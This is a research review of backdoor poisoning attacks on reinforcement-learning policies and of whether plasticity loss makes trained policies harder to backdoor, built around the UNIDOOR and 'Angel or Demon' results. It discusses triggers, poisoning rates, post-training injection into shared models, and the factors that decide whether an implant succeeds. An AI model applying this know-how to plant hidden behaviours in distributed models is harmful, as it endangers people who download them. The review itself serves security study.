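# Why trained neural networks resist new behaviours, and what this means for backdoors in shared policies

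## Background: shared policies, backdoors and plasticity

A neural network that has finished training often learns a new behaviour less readily than one that starts from random weights. Researchers who study attacks on reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, noticed this while planting backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the network's input contains a chosen signal. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that backdoors were, on average, harder to plant in trained networks than in new ones. It suggested that the cause was loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn as training goes on.

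The effect matters because people download trained networks from model hubs, which are public sites such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload a model. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) warns that some of these downloads may contain backdoors. "DRL" is deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. If trained networks do resist new behaviours, then altering a good network before passing it on is harder than corrupting it during its original training. Whether this protects people who download networks depends on how large the resistance is, what causes it and how easily an attacker can get round it.

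### Reinforcement learning in brief

The program that learns is called the agent. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In Lunar Lander, a standard test task, the agent must land a small spacecraft between two flags. The state is a list of readings, including whether each leg has touched the ground, and the actions include firing the main engine and doing nothing. The record of one step (state, action, reward) is called a transition, and one complete run of the task is called an episode.

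The policy is the network that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Usually it produces a probability for each possible action instead of a single choice. Training adjusts the policy's weights to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. A policy has converged when its performance on the task stops improving.

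In reinforcement learning, unlike training on a fixed collection of pictures, the agent's behaviour determines which states it meets, so its training data keep shifting even when the environment stays the same (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024).

Most of the backdoor experiments use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agent acts for a while under its current policy. PPO then estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, a quantity called the advantage, $\hat{A}$. A second network, the critic, supplies the expectation. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Without some restraint a single update could change the policy far too much,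 so PPO tracks the ratio $r$ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of

$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio inside a narrow band around 1. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 0.50. Raising that to 0.60 brings the ratio to 1.2, and raising it further earns nothing more. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a cheap approximation to a strict limit on how far the policy may move. The restraint applies to each update separately, so a long run of updates can still carry a policy a long way from where it began.

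### What a backdoor does to a policy

The signal that activates a backdoor is its trigger, and the action the attacker wants it to cause is the target action. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the group behind *UNIDOOR*, reports an example from Lunar Lander. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent averaged a score of about 244, which is a competent landing. With the trigger active, it kept firing its main engine, crashed, and averaged about −883. A policy that picks its actions at random averages about −175.

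The damage varies with the task. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the score fell from about 498 to 8, below the random policy's 18. In Bipedal Walker it fell from about 214 to −122, roughly what a random policy gets. These backdoors trigger one action each time the trigger appears, so the attacker ruins a whole episode by keeping the trigger on.

In these experiments the trigger is typically an unusual value in a single sensor reading. Ashcraft and colleagues were more worried about triggers that occur naturally in the environment, because these let an attacker set off the backdoor without tampering with the signal between the sensor and the network. They found that such triggers could be harder to implement and harder for a network to learn, but still worked.

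A backdoored policy can pass ordinary testing. In LavaWorld, the simplest task that Ashcraft and colleagues built, the agent crosses a small grid to a green square while avoiding squares of lava. The backdoored agents reached the goal in 98–99% of episodes without the trigger, compared with 98% for clean agents, but walked into the lava in 98% of episodes when the trigger was present. These figures somewhat overstate how reliably the attack works, because they cover only agents that had learned both behaviours, and many of the training runs across the study never converged.

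Attackers usually train a backdoor into a policy by corrupting a small share of the agent's experience, so that the policy learns to associate the trigger with the target action. Ma and colleagues capped the share at 0.4% of transitions in *Angel or Demon*, but Ashcraft and colleagues poisoned two of every ten training environments in LavaWorld.

### Measuring success and stealth

An attacker wants a backdoor to work when triggered and go unnoticed otherwise. The attack success rate measures how well the backdoor works, as the share of triggered inputs on which the policy takes the target action. When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, an exact match is unlikely, so researchers count any action within a small distance of the target.

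The baseline attack success rate depends on the task, because a policy that ignores the trigger can still take the target action by chance. In CartPole, where the only actions are push left and push right, this happens much of the time. In a task with several continuous joints, it almost never happens. A rate of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of a working backdoor in CartPole but strong evidence in a robot task, so comparisons are safest within a single task.

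Benign performance measures stealth. It is the policy's score on its ordinary task with no trigger present, rescaled so that different tasks are comparable:

$$\text{benign performance} = \frac{\text{average score} - B_l}{B_u - B_l}$$

$B_l$ is the score of a random policy and $B_u$ is the target score for the task. Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. In CartPole the published target is 475. If a random policy scores 20, a backdoored policy that averages 384 has a benign performance of 0.80.

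Neither attack success rate nor benign performance is enough on its own to judge a backdoor, as *UNIDOOR* shows with two results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One attack method left benign performance at 0.956, but the policy took the target action on only 5.3% of triggered inputs, so the backdoor hardly worked. Another reached an attack success rate of 0.994 but cut benign performance to 0.218, so the robot could barely do its job and anyone testing it would have noticed. Averaging the two measures gives about 0.50 and 0.61, which makes both attacks look half successful.

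For this reason Ma and colleagues relied in *UNIDOOR* on the harmonic mean, which stays low unless both numbers are high:

$$\text{harmonic mean} = \frac{2 \times \text{benign performance} \times \text{attack success rate}}{\text{benign performance} + \text{attack success rate}}$$

The two Hopper attacks scored 0.089 and 0.338 on this measure. (Applying the formula to the figures above gives slightly higher values, because the researchers computed the harmonic mean for each backdoor and then averaged the results.) The researchers' own method, with benign performance of 0.819 and an attack success rate of 0.846, scored 0.831. The harmonic mean doesn't show that the policy that scored 0.338 is nearly useless as a robot controller. It is hard to see who would deploy that policy, so the two components are worth reading alongside the harmonic mean.

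### Two points at which an attacker can act

The experiments compare two situations. In from-scratch injection, the attacker implants the backdoor while the provider is training the policy from random weights, so the policy learns the backdoor and its ordinary task at the same time. The attacker might be an employee of the provider or a contractor hired to do the training.

In post-training injection, the provider has released a clean policy. The attacker downloads it, trains it further to add the backdoor, and uploads the altered version for others to use. The attacker controls this additional training completely but, in the scenario *UNIDOOR* describes, does not know which algorithm or settings the provider used. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma and colleagues include in this scenario companies that fine-tune or repackage other people's models, and providers who tamper with their own. They note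 that altering a finished agent is often cheaper and more convenient than training one from scratch. However, an attacker who alters a finished agent must overcome the trained network's resistance to new behaviour. Malicious uploads to model hubs have already occurred.

Resistance here means how much worse a trained network learns a new behaviour than a randomly initialised network does, given the same task, trigger, target action, share of corrupted experience and amount of training. One difference between the networks is unavoidable: the trained network has already learned its ordinary task and has to keep it, while the new network learns the task and the behaviour together. A measured shortfall may therefore reflect a weaker ability to learn, interference between the old behaviour and the new one, or both.

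### Plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn something new. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a network as having lost plasticity if it cannot optimise its objective as effectively as a randomly initialised network can. This definition fits the backdoor comparison best, and it treats plasticity as a property of the weights from which learning starts. The loss need not be permanent, since a network can pass through a region where learning is slow and then leave it.

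Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, turn the same comparison into a formula. Without the terms that allow for remedies and for a sequence of tasks, it comes to

$$\text{loss of plasticity} = c\left(O(\theta_{\text{trained}})\right) - c\left(O(\theta_{\text{random}})\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the starting weights, $O$ for a training procedure with a fixed budget, and $c$ for the error on the new task once that training is over. If the trained network ends with an error of 0.30 and the random one with 0.20, the loss of plasticity is 0.10. A negative result means that earlier training helped. The budget matters, since a network that learns slowly may look impaired after a thousand updates and perfectly healthy after a million.

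Dohare and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on 100 classes of picture, adding five at a time. At each stage they also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes. The first network initially did better, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

Some studies use a baseline other than a random network. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in rotation and tested after each cycle how efficiently they learned Vietnamese. They compared each model with itself after the first cycle. A decline on this measure shows that the model learns less well than it did after that cycle, but not whether it learns less well than an untrained model.

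If loss of plasticity means learning an objective less well than a fresh network does, then a policy that resists a backdoor has lost plasticity by definition, and calling it that doesn't explain the resistance. For plasticity loss to be an explanation, there must be other evidence of it. The finished policy should also do worse on unrelated new tasks, or its weights should show a measurable change that accounts for the shortfall.

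Researchers use "plasticity" in two senses, which Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, call trainability and generalisability. Trainability is the ability to fit new training data, and generalisability is the ability to do well on unseen data after that training. Lyle and colleagues use "plasticity" to mean trainability. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, were concerned with generalisability. A pretrained network may generalise less well than a fresh one, even when its earlier data came from the same source as the new data.

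A network can still learn to fit new training data after losing some of its ability to generalise from it. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, first trained image classifiers on part of a dataset, sometimes with up to half the labels randomised, and then on the full, correctly labelled dataset. These networks reached near-perfect accuracy on the training images, much like networks trained from scratch, but were less accurate on new images. Methods designed to preserve trainability did not close the gap.

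In reinforcement learning, it is harder to separate a failure to fit new data from a failure to generalise, because there is often no clean split between training and test data. Partly for this reason, Clare Lyle and colleagues, in *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023), defined plasticity by how readily a network can update its predictions. Backdoor experiments have the same problem. A finished policy might fail to fit the corrupted transitions, or it might fit them but miss the trigger in states it has not met before. Either failure lowers the attack success rate, so we cannot tell from the rate alone which one occurred.

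Loss of plasticity, a reduced capacity to learn new things, is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network does badly on things it learned earlier. Post-training injection can run into both problems, and *Angel or Demon* has examples from simulated robots. On Hopper, one attack on a finished policy reached an attack success rate of 0.785 while benign performance dropped to 0.023. The policy learned the backdoor but lost its ordinary skill, which looks much more like forgetting than an inability to learn. On Reacher, a robot-arm task, another attack left benign performance at 1.000 but achieved a success rate of only 0.002. This failure is weak evidence of lost plasticity, because the same method had reached only 0.011 on a network starting from random weights in the *UNIDOOR* experiments.

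## How much harder is it to implant a behaviour in a trained policy?

One research group has directly compared new and already trained policies, first in *UNIDOOR* and then on a larger scale in *Angel or Demon*. On simple control problems, prior training made little difference. On harder problems, the attack success rate was much lower for trained policies, at about 0.2 compared with about 0.6 for new ones in the larger study. It is less certain how much of this difference is due to prior training, because the researchers did not report several settings that could have contributed to it.

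*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) shows that an attacker can also edit a policy's weights directly, without further training. We can infer little about how well this works from the policy's resistance to training.

### One attack on six tasks

In the post-training experiment in *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues tried to add backdoors to trained policies for six tasks from Gym, OpenAI's collection of standard test environments. They tested 21 designs with one backdoor and 17 with several, and averaged the results over three runs with different random seeds. The only attack they tried on trained policies was their own, also named UNIDOOR.

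One study reports that the attack success rate for single backdoors was 10.5 percentage points lower when injected into a trained policy than when injected from scratch. For multiple backdoors, the rate was 1.1 points higher in the trained policy. The researchers took this to mean that, with multiple backdoors, the instability caused by the extra backdoors hindered the attack more than the policy's reduced plasticity did.

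However, the two sides of this comparison cover different tasks. The post-training figures are averages over the six Gym tasks, while the from-scratch figures are averages over thirteen scenarios: the same six tasks, three simulated robots, and two multi-agent games with two learning algorithms each. With multiple backdoors, the seven extra scenarios were much harder for the attacker. When training from scratch, the attack averaged 0.54 on them, compared with 0.84 on the Gym tasks. This lowers the from-scratch average to 0.68, so trained policies, which were tested only on the easier Gym tasks, look no more resistant than new ones. With single backdoors, the attack averaged 0.83 on the extra scenarios and 0.87 on the Gym tasks, so the mismatch mattered much less.

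A fairer comparison uses the six Gym tasks on both sides. The paper doesn't give this comparison, so the last row below shows averages calculated from its results for each task.

| Attack success rate | Single, from scratch | Single, post-training | Multiple, from scratch | Multiple, post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| Acrobot | 0.885 | 0.756 | 0.956 | 0.802 |
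| MountainCar | 0.726 | 0.808 | 0.714 | 0.749 |
| Pendulum | 0.821 | 0.866 | 0.753 | 0.817 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.913 | 0.711 | 0.846 | 0.426 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.891 | 0.333 | 0.790 | 0.333 |
| Average of the six | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

On this basis, the rate falls by 12 points for single backdoors and 15 points for multiple ones, and the apparent exception disappears. The harmonic mean of attack success and benign performance falls by 12 points in both cases. Benign performance was slightly higher after post-training injection, at 0.99 against 0.97 for single backdoors, which is unsurprising because a finished policy is already good at its task.

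The results vary widely between tasks. Bipedal Walker accounts for three-quarters of the fall in the average for single backdoors, and without it the average falls only from 0.87 to 0.83. With multiple backdoors, Bipedal Walker and Lunar Lander account for nearly all of the fall. On CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum, the attack did slightly better on finished policies.

On Bipedal Walker, single backdoors must have worked completely in two of the six runs (two backdoors with three seeds each) and failed completely in the other four. The attack success rate and its harmonic mean with benign performance both averaged 0.333. Benign performance was 1.000, so a run with a success rate of 0.333 would have had a harmonic mean of 0.5. The two averages can only match if each run had a success rate of almost exactly 0 or 1. The multiple-backdoor results fit the same pattern, since one of the two backdoors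 worked in two of the three runs and neither worked in the third.

Finished Bipedal Walker policies therefore usually didn't learn the backdoor at all, but occasionally learned it perfectly. This weakens the protection somewhat, because an attacker who can test the result may only need to try again. Six runs is also a small sample. Suppose all six from-scratch runs had succeeded. If new and finished policies were equally easy to backdoor, a split that uneven would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

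### Four attacks on nine tasks

*Angel or Demon*, a broader study by Ma and colleagues, used nine tasks, 47 backdoor designs and four attack methods (UNIDOOR and the earlier TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets). It mainly tested plasticity interventions, which are changes meant to preserve a network's ability to learn, but 1,128 of its runs used no intervention. Half of these runs attacked new policies and half attacked finished ones, and all used PPO.

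The tasks fall into three groups: classic control (CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and Pendulum), physics control (Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker) and robotic tasks (Hopper, Reacher and Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot). The results without interventions, averaged over the four attacks, were as follows.

| Task group | Attack success, from scratch | Attack success, post-training | Benign performance, from scratch | Benign performance, post-training |
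|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Physics control | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Robotic tasks | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

On the harder tasks, several attack methods did worse on finished policies than on new ones. On physics control, UNIDOOR fell from 0.83 to 0.33, TrojDRL from 0.54 to 0.18, and BadRL from 0.44 to 0.28. On the robots, TrojDRL fell from 0.97 to 0.34, UNIDOOR from 0.89 to 0.26, and SleeperNets from 0.49 to 0.10. BadRL reached only 0.025 on new policies for the robots, so it had little room to fall. Without BadRL, the robotic average falls from 0.79 to 0.24. On classic control, three of the four attacks did slightly better on finished policies and UNIDOOR did slightly worse.

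The two studies use nearly identical Gym backdoors, so their results can also be checked against each other. When the *UNIDOOR* results are sorted into the same groups and each backdoor design counts equally, the score is 0.87 both before and after training on classic control, but falls from 0.87 to 0.50 on physics control. For the same attack, *Angel or Demon* reports 0.80 and 0.77 on classic control, and a fall from 0.83 to 0.33 on physics control. The pattern is the same, but the fall on physics control is noticeably larger in *Angel or Demon*.

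The published SleeperNets results without interventions appear in two sets of tables that should agree, but some of the numbers differ. On physics control, the from-scratch rate is 0.620 in one set and 0.460 in the other, and the post-training rate is 0.109 in one and 0.149 in the other. Even the smallest gap, from 0.460 to 0.149, is a fall of about two-thirds, so the conclusion still holds. Using the lower from-scratch figure would reduce the physics control average from 0.61 to 0.57.

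The robots' benign performance after post-training injection is less certain. The summary lists averages of 0.72 for TrojDRL and 0.83 for BadRL, but a separate breakdown by robot implies 0.45 and 0.49. If the breakdown is right, the 0.75 in the table above should be about 0.59, though the attack success rate would barely change.

### Failure with and without damage

Finished policies failed to learn the backdoor in two ways. On physics control, they kept all their ordinary skill and largely ignored the attack, while on the robots they often lost ordinary skill as well. This loss was clearest on Hopper, where benign performance after the four attacks ranged from 0.02 to 0.54, whereas ordinary training without an attack averaged 0.99 across the nine tasks. Two of these attacks, BadRL and SleeperNets, reached an attack success rate of only 0.002.

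The Hopper policies changed enough to ruin their ordinary performance but didn't learn the backdoor, so the problem wasn't simply that they couldn't change. Either the corrupted experience or the restart of training may have caused the damage. Of the nine tasks, only the robot tasks rescale rewards during training, which is usually done with a running estimate of their size. If that estimate was reset when post-training began, the policy would have received rewards on an unfamiliar scale.

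Continuing to train the same finished policies on clean experience, under the same settings, would be a simple control to help separate these possibilities. Ma and colleagues report ordinary training from scratch but not this control. If Hopper's performance also collapsed in the control, the low attack success rates on Hopper would reflect how training restarted more than resistance to backdoors.

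### Results with other algorithms

Ma and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on two games with several competing agents, Predator-Prey and WorldComm. They used the UNIDOOR attack with two algorithms, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and MADDPG. Unlike PPO, DDPG learns a single action for each state rather than a set of probabilities, and it reuses stored past transitions. MADDPG extends DDPG to several agents, with critics that can use information from all of them during training.

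| Algorithm and game | Attack success, from scratch | Attack success, post-training |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, Predator-Prey | 0.665 | 0.405 |
| DDPG, WorldComm | 0.549 | 0.499 |
| MADDPG, Predator-Prey | 0.654 | 0.000 |
| MADDPG, WorldComm | 0.497 | 0.011 |

Benign performance stayed at 0.95 or above throughout. MADDPG policies showed the strongest resistance in either study, with the attack failing almost completely. With DDPG on WorldComm, finished policies were nearly as easy to backdoor as new ones. The games and backdoors were the same for both algorithms, so resistance seems to depend on the learning algorithm as well as the task.

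These results deserve less weight than the PPO ones because they cover only four backdoors and include no measure of spread. The from-scratch rates also differ widely between the two papers. For DDPG on WorldComm, the same attack with the same backdoors reached 0.976 in *UNIDOOR* but 0.549 in *Angel or Demon*. This 0.43 gap is larger than most of the differences between new and finished policies. The amount of corrupted experience may explain some of the gap. The later paper capped corrupted experience at 0.4%, well below the shares of about 1.6% to 6% in a sensitivity test in the earlier one.

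### When the policy would take the target action anyway

The classic control results are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the target actions are what a skilled policy would do without a backdoor. In one CartPole design, the trigger is a reading that the pole is leaning far to the left, and the target action is to push the cart left, which is how a competent policy catches the pole. In one MountainCar design, the trigger is a reading of maximum speed to the right, and the target action is to accelerate to the right, which is how the car builds enough momentum to climb the hill.

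Such overlaps raise the attack success rate for both kinds of injection, because a policy attacked from scratch also ends up skilled. This makes any difference between the two harder to detect. The nearly equal rates on classic control could mean that simple policies don't resist new behaviours, or that they do and the measurement fails to detect it.

In the physics control tasks, the same problem could make resistance look weaker than it is. Lunar Lander has four actions, so a policy that chose evenly among them would take the target action on a quarter of triggered inputs. The post-training average of 0.23 may include many policies that learned nothing from the attack. Checking this requires knowing how often clean policies take the target action when the trigger is present. Ma and colleagues report that rate for the multi-agent games, where it is 0.000, but not for the PPO tasks.

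### How far the comparison can be trusted

Three seeds per design is few for reinforcement learning, where identical settings can give very different results, and the spreads here are wide. The average is 0.178 ± 0.157 for finished robot policies and 0.277 ± 0.271 for BadRL on physics control. These spreads may partly reflect differences between tasks, so they are hard to use for judging whether a given fall is real. The best evidence for a real fall is that all four attacks did worse on finished policies in both of the harder task groups.

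The PPO networks are also tiny, with hidden layers of 64 tanh units each and roughly 5,000 to 10,000 weights per policy. A network that small may have little spare room for a second behaviour once it has learned the first, so these results may not hold for larger networks. Both studies also come from one group and share much of their design, so a flaw in the common set-up would affect both.

The most serious gap is that neither paper states how long post-training lasted, what learning-rate schedule it followed or how much the policies explored. Each of these could lower attack success in finished policies even if their ability to learn were intact.

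If post-training was shorter than the original training, the finished policies were exposed to fewer corrupted transitions and had less time to learn the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, a million steps of training contain at most 4,000 corrupted transitions, and 100,000 steps contain at most 400. *UNIDOOR* gives step counts for an experiment on removing backdoors (one million for Acrobot and five million for Pendulum), but not for implanting them in finished policies.

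The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. Many PPO programs lower it steadily towards zero over a training run. If post-training began at the low rate where such a schedule ended, the policy would hardly have changed. That would look like the physics control results, where ordinary skill stayed intact and there was little sign of the backdoor. If the rate jumped back to its starting value, large updates could have caused the damage to existing skills seen on Hopper.

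There is some evidence that trained policies are sensitive to training details. In the removal experiment in *UNIDOOR*, repeated changes to the learning rate made benign performance drop sharply and never recover, while further training at the usual settings had a negligible effect on it. In language models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* found that whether training removed a backdoor depended partly on the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) used to insert it.

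A trained policy explores less than a new one because it usually repeats the action it prefers. If it almost never takes the target action, it has little chance to learn that the action now earns a reward. PPO's clip also slows the change. If each update can raise an action's probability by at most 20% of its current value, going from 0.25 to 0.5 takes about 4 updates, while going from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 34. A confident policy would therefore learn the backdoor more slowly even if its weights were as adaptable as a new network's.

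The attacks in *Angel or Demon* partly avoid this problem by placing the target action in some of the corrupted records, so that the policy doesn't have to find it by chance. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues left that step out when attacking new policies, and the attack success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.42 on the robots and from 0.53 to 0.10 on the multi-agent games. Those networks had started from random weights, so a rarely chosen target action can substantially lower attack success even when the network has had no earlier training.

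Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* that plasticity loss is hard to analyse in reinforcement learning because plasticity, exploration and performance are related in complex ways. A cleaner test would give new and finished policies the same number of corrupted transitions and the same learning rate, and make the finished policies explore as widely as the new ones. If the finished policies still learned the implanted behaviour less readily, differences in training conditions would be a much less likely explanation.

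## First view: the trained network has lost some of its ability to learn

If finished policies still learned backdoors poorly after researchers had matched the training conditions, the natural explanation to examine first would be the one in *UNIDOOR*, that training has left the weights in a state from which the network learns slowly. Most of the support for this comes from outside security research. Studies of image classifiers and simulated robots show that earlier training can harm later learning, sometimes after a single change in the data. They also suggest several changes inside the network that could be responsible.

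### Warm-started networks

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that continuing to train a network from its existing weights when new data arrive (a "warm start") can make it less accurate on unseen data than starting again, although a warm start seems sensible. They trained image classifiers to convergence on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and compared them with classifiers trained on all of it from random weights. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on unseen images when trained with Adam, a popular rule for updating weights.

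| Accuracy (%), random start / warm start | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network | 78.0 / 74.4 | 41.4 / 35.0 | 93.6 / 93.5 |
| Three-layer tanh network | 39.4 / 36.1 | 11.6 / 9.9 | 76.7 / 69.4 |
| Logistic regression | 33.8 / 33.3 | 10.2 / 9.9 | 22.4 / 22.2 |

The tanh network, which is the most similar of the three to the policies in the backdoor studies, lost 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.3 on SVHN. Logistic regression lost almost nothing. Its loss has a single minimum, so training ends up in the same place wherever it starts. The harm therefore seems to depend on where the second round of training begins.

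A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to cause damage. Ash and Adams also tried 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size in each round. Some warm-started networks matched fresh ones, but they took just as long to train, and their final weights had little in common with their starting weights. They had matched the fresh networks by forgetting the first round. This would not suit an attacker, who needs the policy to keep its ordinary skill.

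Berariu and colleagues reproduced the result and found that final accuracy fell as they split the data into more stages, especially when successive stages contained different classes. Making the network deeper or wider did not remove the gap. They suggested that training has an early exploratory phase, in which noisy updates move the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss, and a later phase of refinement. A pretrained network already ignores much of the irrelevant detail in its inputs, so its updates are less noisy and it explores less. In line with this, a learning rate ten times higher in the second stage removed much of the gap.

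Like backdoor injection, these experiments change the data only once or a few times, but the losses they found are modest. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) objected in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that the experiments do not directly demonstrate a loss of plasticity, because the underlying data never really changed and the loss Berariu and colleagues saw was small.

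### Primacy bias in reinforcement learning

A larger effect appeared in reinforcement learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past transitions and trains on them repeatedly. In one experiment, after the agent had collected 100 transitions, they updated it 100,000 times on those alone and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further transitions.

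Their next experiment bears on the problem of exploration, which complicates the backdoor comparison. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, perhaps because it had collected poor data. Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored data to a new agent with random weights, and the new agent improved rapidly, approaching the best possible performance. The data were good enough to learn from, but the first network could no longer use them. (The new agent also went on to gather experience of its own, so the separation is not quite complete.)

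Periodically resetting the networks while keeping the stored experience raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656 across a set of simulated control tasks. Discarding the learned weights probably helped because they had become a poor starting point for further learning.

Later work has questioned whether overfitting to early data caused primacy bias in these agents. SAC's critic estimates the value of each action partly from its own earlier estimates, so errors can compound until the estimates grow without limit. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) cites work by Hussing and colleagues that attributes primacy bias to this divergence instead. Bordne and Biedenkapp checked for divergence by training SAC on three tasks with varying amounts of noise. The critic's estimates diverged dramatically on the running four-legged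 robot under heavy observation noise. They did not diverge on a walking humanoid, although the critic's plasticity still fell early in training.

So at least two things can go wrong, and the more catastrophic one depends on a kind of critic that PPO does not use. PPO also discards its experience after a few passes, which makes extreme overtraining on early data less likely. The primacy-bias results show that a trained agent can fail to learn from good data, but they are weaker evidence that a finished PPO policy has this problem.

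### Long sequences of tasks

The most thorough demonstrations use far more changes of task. Dohare and colleagues built a sequence of two-way classification problems from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The network might first learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. For each problem, it made 250 passes through 1,200 training images. The problems stayed equally hard on average, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network had become worse at learning. In the earlier version of the study, they reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about what a linear network achieves.

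Dohare and colleagues also tested PPO on a simulated ant-like robot that had to walk while the friction under its feet changed every two million steps. Standard PPO performed well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Adam was part of the cause. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, and at the usual settings the second average adjusts a hundred times more slowly than the first. If the gradient has long been 1, then jumps to 100 and stays there, the next update is about 3.3 times its normal size and the one after that about 4.3 times. PPO did much better when both averages adjusted at the same rate, though it still declined.

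The size of such a burst depends on the averages the optimiser has stored from earlier training. Someone who downloads only a policy's weights does not get these averages, so their optimiser starts fresh. If an attacker did continue with the old averages, oversized updates might damage the policy without teaching it the backdoor, which is roughly what happened on Hopper.

Newer experiments suggest that many standard tests exaggerate the problem by changing tasks abruptly. Liu and Mou trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, replacing all the labels at each new task. Its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When they blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect for most of the sequence.

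They also proved a theorem about why this might happen. If the network sits near the bottom of a bowl-shaped region of the loss, and each change moves and stretches that bowl only slightly, gradient descent with small enough steps can follow the minimum as it moves. The tolerated change is about

$$\epsilon = \frac{m}{m + \lVert\theta^*\rVert}$$

where $m$ is a margin inside the bowl and $\lVert\theta^*\rVert$ is the size of the weights at the minimum. With a margin of 1, weights of size 9 allow a change of about 10%, but weights of size 99 allow only 1%. The theorem assumes that a new task amounts to a slight linear distortion of the old loss, which real tasks need not satisfy.

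Gradual change can also cause harm. Berariu and colleagues found a generalisation gap even when they gradually moved from training on half the data to training on all of it. Dohare and colleagues found severe loss of plasticity with tanh units in a regression problem whose inputs changed one bit at a time, although that network had only five hidden units.

A backdoor attack is sudden, but it changes very little of the data. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle and colleagues repeatedly randomised different fractions of a dataset's labels. Changing 1% at a time did little harm to the network's ability to learn, but changing 10% made it decline rapidly. Ma and colleagues corrupted an even smaller share of the data in *Angel or Demon*, so the attack itself probably destroys little plasticity. If plasticity loss explains the resistance, most of the loss must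 have happened during the policy's original training.

### Saturated and inactive units

One way for a network to lose plasticity is for its units to stop responding. In the backdoor studies, each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $z$ and outputs $\tanh(z)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. Training sends an error signal backwards through the unit, multiplying it by the slope of the curve:

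$$\frac{d}{dz}\tanh(z) = 1 - \tanh^2(z)$$

At $z = 0.5$ the slope is about 0.79. If the weights into the unit grow sixfold and its inputs stay the same, $z$ becomes 3 and the slope falls to about 0.01, so the gradient passing through the unit shrinks roughly eightyfold. A unit in this flat part of the curve is called saturated.

Saturation also weakens the trigger's effect on the unit's output. Suppose the trigger adds 1 to $z$. If $z$ starts at 0.5, the output rises from 0.46 to 0.91, a change that later layers can easily use. If $z$ starts at 3, the output rises by only 0.004. The policy then has little internal signal for learning to detect the trigger.

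The eightyfold figure sometimes overstates the practical effect. If the weights leading out of the unit have also grown sixfold, they amplify the returning error signal, and the net reduction is about thirteenfold. Adam also compensates, because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. But Adam can't help much if the unit is saturated on triggered inputs and responsive on ordinary ones, because the ordinary inputs then dominate the average gradient.

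Dohare and colleagues found that inactive units accumulate as networks lose plasticity. They mostly studied ReLU units, which output zero whenever $z$ is negative and are "dead" if that happens on every input. In a sequence of 800 tasks with scrambled images of digits, up to a quarter of the units died. Lyle and colleagues studied networks just after the labels changed and saw how units can die. Large updates first undo the network's confident old predictions, and these updates push many units in the same direction on all inputs at once. Some units recover as the network learns the new labels, and others stay dead.

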